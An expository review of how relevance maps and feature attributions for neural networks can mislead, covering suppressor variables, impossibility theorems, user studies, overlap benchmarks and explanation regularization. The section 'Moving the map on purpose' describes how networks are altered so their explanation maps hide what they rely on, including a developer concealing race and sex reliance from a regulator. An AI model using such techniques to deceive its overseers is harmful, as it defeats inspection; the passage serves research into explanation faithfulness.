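A map that describes the model correctly can still mislead its reader about the data. Suppose a model has to predict z, which is either 1 or −1. One sensor records x₁ = z + d, where d is interference unrelated to z. A second sensor records only the interference, so x₂ = d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which always equals z, so the model uses x₂ even though x₂ is unrelated to z. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* to show a weakness that many explanation methods share.

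If z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. LRP-0 gives x₁ a relevance of 4 and x₂ a relevance of −3. These scores add up to the output, and they correctly predict the effect of setting either input to zero. Setting x₂ to zero, for instance, raises the output by 3, from 1 to 4.

The second sensor's reading, x₂, contains no information about z, but a reader would probably take its relevance of −3 to mean that it is evidence against z = 1. If the interference were −3 instead, the inputs would be −2 and −3, and LRP-0 would give them −2 and 3. The second sensor would then seem to support z = 1, although z had not changed.

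Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction without being predictive itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppressors are common. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct for this. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs.

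A relevance map doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor, which makes wrong cues harder to detect. High relevance on the lighting may mean that the model treats bright light as a sign of the class, which is a fault, or that it corrects for the light, which is a strength. Removal tests don't help, since Wilming and colleagues show that they also assign importance to suppressors.

Changing the real interference does separate the two cases. If d rises from 3 to 5, the sensor values become 6 and 5, and the output is still 1. Editing x₂ alone from 3 to 5 changes the output to −1. So to test whether a classifier's answers depend on the lighting, it is better to take new photographs in different light than to edit the bright pixels of an old one.

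Another remedy uses the data to compute the map. In deep Taylor decomposition, relevance depends on a root point, where the output is zero. LRP-0 corresponds to the root (0, 0). The point (3, 3), which the sensors would record if there were only interference, is also a root. Using this root gives x₁ a relevance of 1 × (4 − 3) = 1 and x₂ a relevance of −1 × (3 − 3) = 0, which is the desired result. But the model alone doesn't show which root is better. Finding the better one requires estimating the interference from the data, and most methods, including standard LRP, use only the model and one input.

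Haufe and colleagues list LRP among the methods with this weakness and conclude that such methods cannot reliably diagnose models or data. They count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The −3 is wrong by that standard, but it is right as a description of what this model computes, since the model does subtract x₂. Their criticism therefore applies more to conclusions about the world, such as "this patch of tissue is a sign of disease", than to conclusions about the model. Wilming and colleagues add that their analysis covers a linear model with two inputs, and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target.

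### An impossibility theorem and its scope

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods, defined by two properties, cannot be guaranteed to show whether the output changes when a given input changes slightly.

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over some baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data.
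- A method is linear if it treats separate parts of a model separately. When the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score that the method would give its function alone. (The model itself need not be linear.)

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question, and that the models can combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

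Under these assumptions, no procedure that uses only the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether the output stays constant or rises near the current input. The same holds for any other pair of ways the output could behave there. In each case, the procedure's sensitivity and specificity, each measured for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1.

Two models with a single input show why. The input is 4 and the baseline is 0. Model A always outputs 5. Model B outputs 5 at 0, falls to 1 at 2, and then rises with a slope of 2, reaching 5 again at 4. Because each model's outputs at 0 and 4 are equal, a complete method must give the input a score of 0 in both. Near 4, however, A is flat and B is rising. The score depends on the model's behavior far from 4, where a flexible model can behave in whatever way produces the same score.

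This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that trained networks behave this way. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance in almost all cases. On the three image datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for nearby inputs) did no better. But the image experiments tested single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own. Checking whether a model relies on a source tag is easier, because the tag covers many pixels that can be changed together.

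The theorem does not apply as it stands to LRP, which has no baseline and can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. In an ordinary ReLU network, LRP-0 equals gradient times input, and its scores need not add up to any difference in output. It gives 0 for model A and 2 × 4 = 8 for model B, so it tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for this question if the change is small enough. LRP-0 distinguishes the two models only because it is not complete. A version that enforced conservation exactly would have to give the single input the whole score of 5 in both models, so it could not tell them apart. The theorem also does not cover rules that ignore negative contributions, because they are not linear, but this is no evidence that they answer the question correctly.

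The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM either. Grad-CAM scores positions in a feature map rather than inputs, and after averaging, removing negative values and rescaling, its scores do not add up to a difference in output. HiResCAM is complete and linear in the networks where it is exact, but the part of the network it explains there is itself linear, so the theorem's flexibility condition does not hold.

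To test whether a model relies on a particular cue, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate. Under these conditions, about 20,000 runs can detect a small effect with over 90% probability and no false alarms. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed far fewer runs because they already knew from the map where to look, and the effect was large.

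### How people read the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, and another saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user chooses in advance.

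| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues stress that only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. But the maps did lower its rating from 4 to 3, while people without explanations noticed no problem. Whether that is a success depends on whether a map is expected to establish that a model is faulty or only to raise doubts.

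Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, counts the same result as a benefit. Her review covers 68 user studies of relevance maps for images, 57% of which used Grad-CAM. Of the 47 studies that compared showing people maps with giving them no explanation, 55% reported some benefit, 70% some null result and 30% some harm. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Two earlier reviews of explanations in general found no improvement over AI assistance alone, but each included only two or three studies of image classification.

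The evidence that maps help people was most consistent for finding faults and biases in a model. Maps usually did not help laypeople, or doctors reading medical scans, to classify images themselves. They also did not help people understand why a model confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked much the same whether the model was right or wrong. The choice of explanation method generally mattered less than the task.

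Müller also describes typical misreadings of relevance maps. When a map marks a sensible region, people tend to assume the answer is correct, and they agree with the model more often even when it is wrong. In one study, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images. Developers who had found one apparent fault in a few maps sometimes stopped looking for others. Maps did help participants recognise that a model relied on an artefact in the data, but were less helpful for recognising that it did not. This evidence is limited because most participants were laypeople and only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis.

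## Does overlap with the right region show that the model relies on it?

Researchers often evaluate relevance maps by localization, which is how well a map overlaps a region someone marked in advance, such as the outline of a tumour. A high score shows that the model relies on that region only if the map is also faithful, which overlap cannot establish. Experimenters have increased overlap without a matching gain in removal tests, and have moved maps off the relevant object while barely changing the network's accuracy.

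### Three measures of overlap

The pointing game measures the percentage of images in which the pixel with the highest relevance lies inside the marked region. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced two measures that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of total relevance that lies inside the region. If the region contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside it.

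Suppose a map has nine cells, and the marked region is the left column.

| | Left (marked) | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Centre | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three measures give different results for this map. The highest score, 9, is in the left column, so the map gets a perfect result in the pointing game. The column holds 12 of the 20 points of relevance, so the mass accuracy is 0.60. Of the three highest scores, 9, 4 and 3, only the 9 is in the column, so the rank accuracy is 0.33. A random ranking would average the same, because the column covers a third of the map.

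These measures need one non-negative score per pixel, but many methods produce positive and negative scores for each of a pixel's three colour values. Researchers have to combine these scores, and how they do it affects the result. Squaring every score in the example raises the mass accuracy from 0.60 to 0.77 without changing the other two measures.

### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras and colleagues built the CLEVR-XAI benchmark so that they would know which objects in each image mattered. It has 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The objects' positions, colours, sizes and materials are random. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that generates the question also records which object it concerns, so it can supply an exact mask of that object.

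The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones that can involve comparison, counting or spatial relations. Arras and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on a Relation Network, which processes every pair of positions in its last feature maps together with the question. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly.

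The table gives average scores for some of the methods on correctly answered questions. The scores for complex questions use the strictest mask and exclude counting questions.

| Method | Mass, simple | Rank, simple | Mass, complex | Rank, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
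| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

LRP came first on every measure, and Grad-CAM came last or next to last. Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low scores to its averaging of the gradient over positions, which matters a great deal when the question concerns one object among several. Its coarse grid probably contributed too. For large objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's, but its mass accuracy of 0.29 was still the lowest.

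The comparison of mass accuracy was slightly uneven. Arras and colleagues combined colour values in whichever way gave each method its best score, and for mass accuracy the best ways involved squaring. They did not square Grad-CAM's scores, because its maps have only one non-negative score per position. But squaring cannot explain the gap in rank accuracy.

They also tuned each method's settings on the simple questions. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with a black baseline, but 0.71 and 0.53 with the average colour of the training images. LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer, and best with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the pixel rule at the input. The methods ranked in much the same order on the complex questions without retuning, so tuning does not explain the whole result.

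LRP's success with the positive-only rule seems to contradict Sixt and colleagues' finding that this rule gives nearly the same map for every class. Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem may become serious only in very deep networks, since their own network had 12 layers. Another explanation is that Arras and colleagues varied the question, while Sixt and colleagues varied the class being explained. Changing the question changes the activations inside the Relation Network, and the positive-only rule divides relevance according to those activations. The map can move from the sphere to a cube when the question changes, even if it would look the same for the answers "metal" and "rubber". Arras and colleagues explained only the answer that the network gave, so their scores do not show whether LRP can distinguish the reasons for different answers to one question.

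### When an accurate model must use the marked object

The scores measure faithfulness only if the network used the masked object. For questions about colour, there is a good argument that it did, which doesn't depend on the maps. The colours are random, so the rest of the scene contains almost no information about the colour of the sphere. A network that ignored the sphere would have to guess among eight colours and usually be wrong. The argument is weaker for questions about shape because, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, a network could use the object's shadow, which lies outside the mask.

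Even for colour, the argument shows only that the network uses the sphere. It may also use other objects, for example to rule them out while looking for the one the question describes. On the simple questions, LRP put 85% of the relevance on the target and 96% on objects of any kind, so about 11% fell on other objects. That 11% could be an error in the maps or a correct record of how the network found the target, but it lowers the score either way.

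For complex questions, it is unclear which objects belong in the mask. For a question about how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the strictest mask contains only the cube, although the answer also depends on the other objects. LRP's mass accuracy on complex questions rose from 0.82 with the strictest mask to 0.91 with one that included every object selected at any step of the question.

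Arras and colleagues also check their assumption that the network relies on the target object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for colour questions, where the network has to use the object, and 0.85 for all simple questions, so they conclude that the network focuses on the target object whatever the question. This reasoning is circular because it uses the maps to find out what the network relies on, then uses that finding to judge the maps. Changing the object and asking the question again would test reliance without a map.

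With ordinary photographs, there is usually no independent argument that the model must use the object. Arras and colleagues mention image models that have reported sheep in pictures of empty green hills. A faithful map of such a model would score poorly on overlap, as with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' boxes. The pointing game is especially easy to win with photographs because the object is often in the middle, so always pointing to the centre does well.

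We can use overlap to judge a model if we already know that the map is faithful, or to judge the map if we already know what the model relies on. If we know neither, a high overlap score may only mean that the method tends to highlight objects.

### More overlap on brain scans

Medical researchers often have neither. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that makes Grad-CAM maps more consistent, and measured its effects on overlap and faithfulness separately. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with brain tumours, and radiologists had outlined every tumour. A ResNet-50 network had to classify each tumour as a meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour.

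The method, contrastive Grad-CAM consistency, is based on the idea that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or crop its map in the same way. During training, the program transforms each scan xᵢ by a random transformation Tᵢ. It then compares the transformed map of the original scan, Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)), with the maps of all the transformed scans in the batch. The penalty for scan i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

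where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)) and the map of transformed scan j, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. Suppose a batch has two scans, and the map's similarity is 0.9 to its own counterpart and 0.5 to the other scan's map. The penalty is then 0.37. If the similarity to its own counterpart rises to 1, the penalty falls to 0.31. The training program adds a quarter of this penalty to the usual classification loss. It never uses the tumour outlines, and a map that marked the same piece of skull before and after a flip would satisfy it just as well as one that marked the tumour.

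Akter and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
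| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures rose for all three kinds of tumour, but scores improved on one of the three removal tests, worsened on another and stayed the same on the third. The removal tests therefore don't consistently support the conclusion that the new network relied more on tumours, which someone could have drawn from the overlap scores alone.

They do not refute it either. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the spread between patient groups, and Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from them. All three removal tests also follow each map's own ranking, so they measure how well the map describes its network. Using the radiologists' outlines to blank out the tumours would test more directly whether the new network relied on them more than the old one did.

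The removal tests may have another problem, which shows up in the results for individual tumour types. With ordinary training, meningiomas had high scores for both insertion (0.96) and deletion (0.69), while pituitary tumours had low scores for both (0.43 and 0.07). This may be because the network tends to label damaged scans "meningioma" regardless of where the damage is. Scores for a random order of removal would help to check this, but Akter and colleagues do not report them.

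A network might also classify these scans well without using the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wallis and Buvat, which showed that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image, using cues such as anatomy and the choice of slice. For example, a slice that shows a pituitary tumour presumably passes through the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy could reveal the tumour type. Both networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the peak of the map was inside the tumour in only 7% of cases with ordinary training and 13% with consistency training. The networks may have used other cues, although Grad-CAM's coarse grid also makes it hard for the peak to land inside a small tumour. If they did, a map that overlaps more with the tumour could be less faithful.

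The study covers one dataset, one type of network, one explanation method and one random seed. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the scan, which may have removed important anatomy. Akter and colleagues also did not measure whether the maps became more consistent, which was what the method was meant to achieve. Their results clearly show that overlap and removal scores can change separately, but they do not show how often this happens.

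### Moving the map on purpose

Consistency training changes a network partly by rewarding changes in its maps. Two papers from 2019 went further, altering networks to produce misleading maps. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this by adding parts to a network that have no effect on its answers.

For example, the two-by-two feature map in the section on Grad-CAM had activations of 2, 4, 0 and 0, the average gradient was 1, and the class score was 4. Suppose we add a second feature map whose activation is always 100 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Each of its positions has a weight of 100, so it adds 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the class score, and a new bias of −10,000 cancels this. The score is still 4, and the network's outputs are unchanged for every image. But Grad-CAM multiplies the new feature map by its average gradient, 100, which gives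 10,000 at the bottom right. After scaling, nothing else in the map is visible. HiResCAM would also give 10,000 there, since it multiplies the same activation by the same gradient.

Viering and colleagues used this method on VGG-16 to make every Grad-CAM map show a smiley face. The network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.59%. In another version, they added a small detector for a smiley sticker. Maps of ordinary photographs looked normal, but maps of pictures with stickers marked the stickers, even though the stickers affected the answer no more than in the original network. Maps of ordinary photographs would not reveal this change, though inspecting the network's structure would.

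In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained existing ImageNet networks further, changing only the weights, with a penalty for any difference between the relevance maps and the maps they wanted. One penalty moved relevance to the edges of the picture. On VGG19, it succeeded by their criterion for 89% of 10,000 test images with Grad-CAM and 88% with LRP, while accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.5% and 71.8% respectively. Another penalty swapped the maps for two classes, so that in pictures containing both, the map for "African elephant" marked the fire engine. This worked for about 95% of test images with LRP on VGG19, but almost never on a DenseNet.

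Unlike Viering and colleagues' networks, these networks did not give exactly the same outputs as the originals, so the further training might have changed what they relied on. Heo and colleagues tested this for one DenseNet, which they had trained to give low Grad-CAM scores to the regions that had originally scored highest. They removed parts of 10,000 images in the order given by the original network's maps, and the predictions of the original and altered networks deteriorated almost identically. Removing parts in the order given by the altered network's own maps harmed predictions less than removing them at random. So the altered network still relied on much the same regions as before, but its maps highlighted others.

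These experiments show that a network's behaviour does not determine which parts of an image its map highlights. If two networks give the same output for every image, any change to an image affects both in the same way. When their maps differ, at least one map must be wrong about those effects. A sensible-looking map is therefore poor evidence when the person presenting it has a reason to make it look sensible. Heo and colleagues describe a developer who hides an income classifier's reliance on race and sex from a regulator by altering the maps instead of correcting the model.

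Deliberate tampering does not show that ordinary training produces misleading maps. Viering and colleagues say that Grad-CAM has been useful for normally trained networks, but that nobody knows exactly which conditions a network must meet for its maps to be accurate. It is therefore hard to rule out that ordinary training sometimes violates those conditions by accident.

### Training on marked regions

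The same kind of penalty can be put to better use if people mark the parts of each training example that ought to matter, and the model is penalized when its maps disagree with those marks. Several studies have found that models trained this way do better on new kinds of data, which suggests that the training can change what a model relies on as well as its maps.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) provide some of the best evidence in *VISFIS*. They trained models to answer questions about images, including CLEVR-XAI scenes, and tested them on a different mix of question types from the training set. Their method rewards a model for producing maps that match the marks, for answering correctly when given only the marked objects, and for being unsure when given only the others. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, the method reached 43.78% accuracy, compared with 36.80% for ordinary training and 39.08%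 for the best training without marks. With random marks, accuracy was 33.28%, so the improvement depended on what was marked.

More overlap does not explain this improvement. The most accurate model's maps had a rank correlation with the marks of about 0.23, lower than the ordinary model's 0.29 or so. Rewarding maps that matched the marks did raise accuracy on its own, to 41.61%, but training on the marked objects alone, which involves no maps, helped nearly as much, raising it to 40.91%.

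Ying and colleagues also examined four million individual answers. Among answers whose maps did well in removal tests, about 90% were correct when the map agreed fully with the marks, and about 12.5% were correct when it agreed least. When the maps did badly in removal tests, agreement had almost no relation to correctness. This is a correlation, but it supports the view that overlap is informative only when a map is also faithful.

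In text classification, a model can learn to give high relevance scores to the words people marked without relying on those words more. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a model to judge film reviews and rewarded it when the attention weights in its top layer agreed with the marked words. On a scale where 100 means that every marked word ranks above every unmarked one, agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6. But when they measured agreement with DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through all the layers and was not used in training, it was 58.5 before and 58.4 after. The model still did better on reviews from another collection, averaging 93.1 out of 100 instead of 91.0, partly because fewer training runs turned out badly.

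Ferreira and colleagues then forced closer agreement, using attention weights combined across all the layers. This time, agreement also rose under methods not used in training, but the score on the other collection fell to 89.6. They conclude that relying more on the marked words does not seem to be what improves results on new data. However, they measured reliance with attribution methods, so an experiment that changed the marked words would provide stronger evidence.

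Marks can also help as ordinary training data. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) penalized image classifiers when the most influential region lay outside the object's mask. Average accuracy over three networks and two datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.6%. They also trained networks with no reward for any map, using the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds. The better of these methods reached 67.6%, about three quarters of the gain. Accuracy was measured on ordinary test images, and Chen and colleagues state that their overlap scores do not establish causal reliance or robustness to new kinds of data.

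In a smaller experiment in the same study, performance rose while overlap fell. The model had to tap the right button in a screenshot of a phone. Rewarding it for correct taps raised its success rate from 84.6% to 87.7%, while its pointing game score fell from 81.5% to 76.9%. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *From Attribution to Action* that poor masks can make a model worse. Their method, ALIGN, learns its own masks and trains Grad-CAM maps to match them. They report better accuracy than six other methods on images from both familiar and new settings. In theory, they expect this because a change of background will affect a model less if its output hardly responds to the background. That is correct, but the premise concerns the model's output, while the training rewards agreement between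 the mask and the Grad-CAM map. Heo and colleagues' altered DenseNet shows that a map can move away from a region while the output still depends on it. Low Grad-CAM scores on the background therefore do not show that the output hardly responds to it, and testing that requires changing the background.

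## If the map falls on the region a rule refers to, has the model used the rule?

Suppose a network grades scans of tumours, and its relevance maps fall on the tumours. Radiologists call a tumour suspicious if its edge is ragged, so someone who sees the maps may conclude that the network checks for a ragged edge. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The map is faithful, so the marked region really did contribute to the score.
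2. The model therefore relies on the region, and changing the region would change the output.
3. A model that relies on the region a rule refers to, and answers correctly, applies the rule.

Tests of randomization, removal and overlap show that premises 1 and 2 often fail. Premise 3 is false even when they hold, because a map shows where the relevance lies, and a model can compute many different things from the same region. For example, a network that measured only the size of each tumour would also rely on the tumour.

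*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the same objection to saliency maps. For example, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for bird classifiers usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical. They don't show whether the network used the colour, the texture, the shape of a body part or the arrangement of the parts.

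### Two marks that match

A small example shows how badly the inference can go wrong. An image contains two marks with colours a and b, where 0 is white and 1 is black. The rule is "yes if the marks match". Two models each compute a score and answer "yes" if it is above 0.75:

- Model M computes 1 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a). It starts at 1 and subtracts any difference between the colours.
- Model S computes (a + b)/2, the average amount of black.

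| Marks (a, b) | Correct answer | Model M | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1, yes | 1, yes |
| (1, 0) | no | 0, no | 0.5, no |
| (0, 1) | no | 0, no | 0.5, no |
| (0, 0) | yes | 1, yes | 0, no |

Model M applies the rule. Model S answers "yes" only if both marks are black, so it is wrong when both are white. If the data never include two white marks, both models are always right on that data.

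For two black marks, LRP-0 gives model S a map of (0.5, 0.5), with all the relevance on the rule's region. The map is faithful in that its scores correctly predict the effect of whitening either mark or both, since S is linear. S also relies on the marks, because whitening one changes its answer to "no". So premises 1 and 2 are true of S, and S answers every available image correctly, but it doesn't apply the rule.

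Model M has a map of (0, 0). Both of its ReLUs output zero when the marks match, so the bias receives all the relevance. But M depends on both marks, since whitening either one lowers its score from 1 to 0. Anyone who chose between the models by overlap would pick S, which lacks the rule.

Whitening both marks at once lowers S's score to 0 but leaves M's at 1, because the marks match again. This makes things no clearer to someone who expects the score to fall when the evidence disappears. The whitened image, (0, 0), is the only one on which the models' answers differ, and LRP-0 gives both models a blank map for it.

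M's blank map is partly a quirk of how LRP-0 treats the bias. If a program shared the bias equally between the two hidden neurons, then used the flat rule to pass their relevance to the marks, M's map would be (0.5, 0.5). S has exactly the same map, so this change would remove the misleading difference between the two maps, but they would then not distinguish M from S at all.

The map also depends on how a network implements the rule. A third model, N, computes ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(1 − a − b), which detects matches instead of mismatches. N gives the same scores as M for all four images, but for two black marks LRP-0 produces the map (1, 1) and assigns −1 to a bias. Scaled to its maximum and drawn in colour, this map is identical to the heatmap for S. A model that has the rule can therefore have a blank map or a full one, and neither distinguishes it from a model that lacks the rule.

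Other attribution methods have the same problem with M. M outputs 1 for two black marks and also for a baseline of two white marks, so the scores from any complete method must add up to 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each mark a score of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a more general result about functions with true-or-false inputs. It counts an input as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that is enough to fix the output. For any even number of inputs from four upwards, some function has a case in which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant input has a nonzero value.

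Someone who knows that a model applies the matching rule can predict its answer for two white marks, but a map of two black marks doesn't support that prediction. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from an online user study. LRP maps helped people notice particular image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them only a little in predicting its output for new images.

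### Rules that no region expresses

The matching rule refers to two specific marks, but other rules concern relations among everything in the picture, so there is no smaller region for a map to highlight.

*Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) presents test images designed for studying such rules. A Kandinsky Figure is a square image of separate geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which a given statement is true. In the paper's main example, every figure has four objects, and the statement is that they form two same-shape pairs, one with matching colours and the other with different colours.

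Two red circles, a blue triangle and a yellow triangle fit this statement. If the yellow triangle turns blue, they no longer fit it. A person has to inspect all four objects to apply the rule, so the rule's region is every object in the image.

Müller and Holzinger also give two wrong hypotheses about the pattern. "Two pairs of objects with the same shape" is too loose, and "two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is too narrow. Checking either one also involves all four objects. A network that had learned the true rule, the loose one or the narrow one would accept the original figure, and a faithful map could mark the same objects in each case.

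The relative sizes of the four scores might differ between the networks, but nobody knows how to infer a rule from a pattern of scores, and two networks with the same rule can have different scores, as models M and N do. Testing the networks on new figures easily distinguishes the hypotheses. Two red circles with two blue triangles satisfy only the loose rule. Two red squares with a blue and a yellow circle satisfy the true rule but not the narrow one.

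Some rules also depend on what is missing. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* describes synthetic DNA sequences with an XOR rule, under which a positive sequence must contain exactly one of the patterns GCTCAT and CGCTTG. In a positive sequence, the maps could highlight only the pattern that was present, although the absence of the other was just as important. When a negative sequence contained both, along with a third planted pattern, every method scored all three positive or all three negative, so the maps did not show that GCTCAT and CGCTTG cannot both appear in a positive sequence.

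Spatial arrangement causes similar difficulties. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues point out in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (2024) that a teapot and a vase may share parts such as a handle and a spout and differ mainly in their arrangement. Their method, CoReX, uses a variant of LRP to compute a separate map for each filter. It treats the filters as concepts, such as "handle", and learns logical rules about where the concepts appear, such as "the spout is right of the handle", which holds only for teapots that face right.

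A statement like this expresses something a heatmap cannot. But the learned rules are a substitute for the network, and they are judged largely by whether they reproduce its answers on a set of images. If that set contained no pair of white marks, the rule "both marks are black" would reproduce the answers of M as well as those of S.

Newer models that answer questions about images raise the same problem. Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, studied questions about whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. They divided each relevance map into eight directions around the reference object, and measured the angle between the direction with the most relevance and the true direction of the target. Random maps were wrong by about 90 degrees. For the model Qwen2-VL-7B, they found these average errors on three sets of images:

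| Map | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 63.1° | 53.5° | 54.8° |
| Best of the model's maps | 61.1° | 49.4° | 47.1° |
| Target's box filled in evenly, no model | 32.7° | 15.0° | 14.2° |

The evenly filled box did far better than any map of the model, although it involves no computation about left or right. A low error therefore shows only that the relevance lies on the target. A model that found the cup and then guessed its position could have a perfect score. Tan and colleagues say that their results describe attribution methods rather than the model's internal representation of space. They also found that further training and newer versions of a model could raise accuracy while the angular error stayed the same or got worse.

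### Networks trained on logical formulas

M and S are toy models, and trained networks might behave better.

 Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested this on data for which the correct rule is known exactly.

They generated the data from logical formulas. In a typical dataset, each example has eight true-or-false inputs. Two feed an AND gate, two an OR gate and two an XOR gate, and a further gate combines the three results into the answer. The last two inputs feed nothing, so they are irrelevant. XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true, which makes the matching rule its opposite. There were 21 datasets, each based on every possible combination of inputs. The formula determines which inputs are enough to fix each gate's output:

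| Gate | Output | Inputs that are enough to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| AND | true | all of them |
| AND | false | any one false input |
| OR | true | any one true input |
| OR | false | all of them |
| XOR | true | all of them |
| XOR | false | any two true inputs, or all of them if all are false |

Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, and applied 14 attribution methods to them. Their main results cover the networks that answered every test case correctly, about 75% of the total. Training used most of the possible combinations and testing used the rest, so these networks had little chance of succeeding through a shortcut like that of S. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether, when a network has the rule, its maps fall on the inputs the rule requires.

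The main measure is the percentage of cases in which at least one required input scored lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The table also gives each method's average rank among the 14 (1 is best) on datasets with only one type of gate. The ranks combine the main measure with several others.

| Method | Required input below an irrelevant one | Rank, AND | Rank, OR | Rank, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
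| LRP | 46% | 9.06 | 9.13 | 8.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 46% | 9.56 | 9.50 | 9.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 4.50 | 5.06 | 4.75 |
| Feature permutation | 35% | 7.81 | 8.94 | 3.50 |

(Feature permutation shuffles one input's values between examples and measures the change in the output.)

The maps contain information about the formula, since they failed less often than a random order would. With two required inputs and two irrelevant ones, a random order would fail in five out of six cases. But LRP and Grad-CAM still failed in nearly half of cases, and even integrated gradients, the best method on this measure, failed in about a quarter.

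The ranks compare the methods with one another, so they don't show which gate was hardest. Schwenke and Atzmueller report that all the methods performed poorly when the formula included XOR, and that none consistently captured all the required inputs in any setting. Most methods did worse when an answer required every input than when one of several was enough, though Grad-CAM tended to show the opposite pattern.

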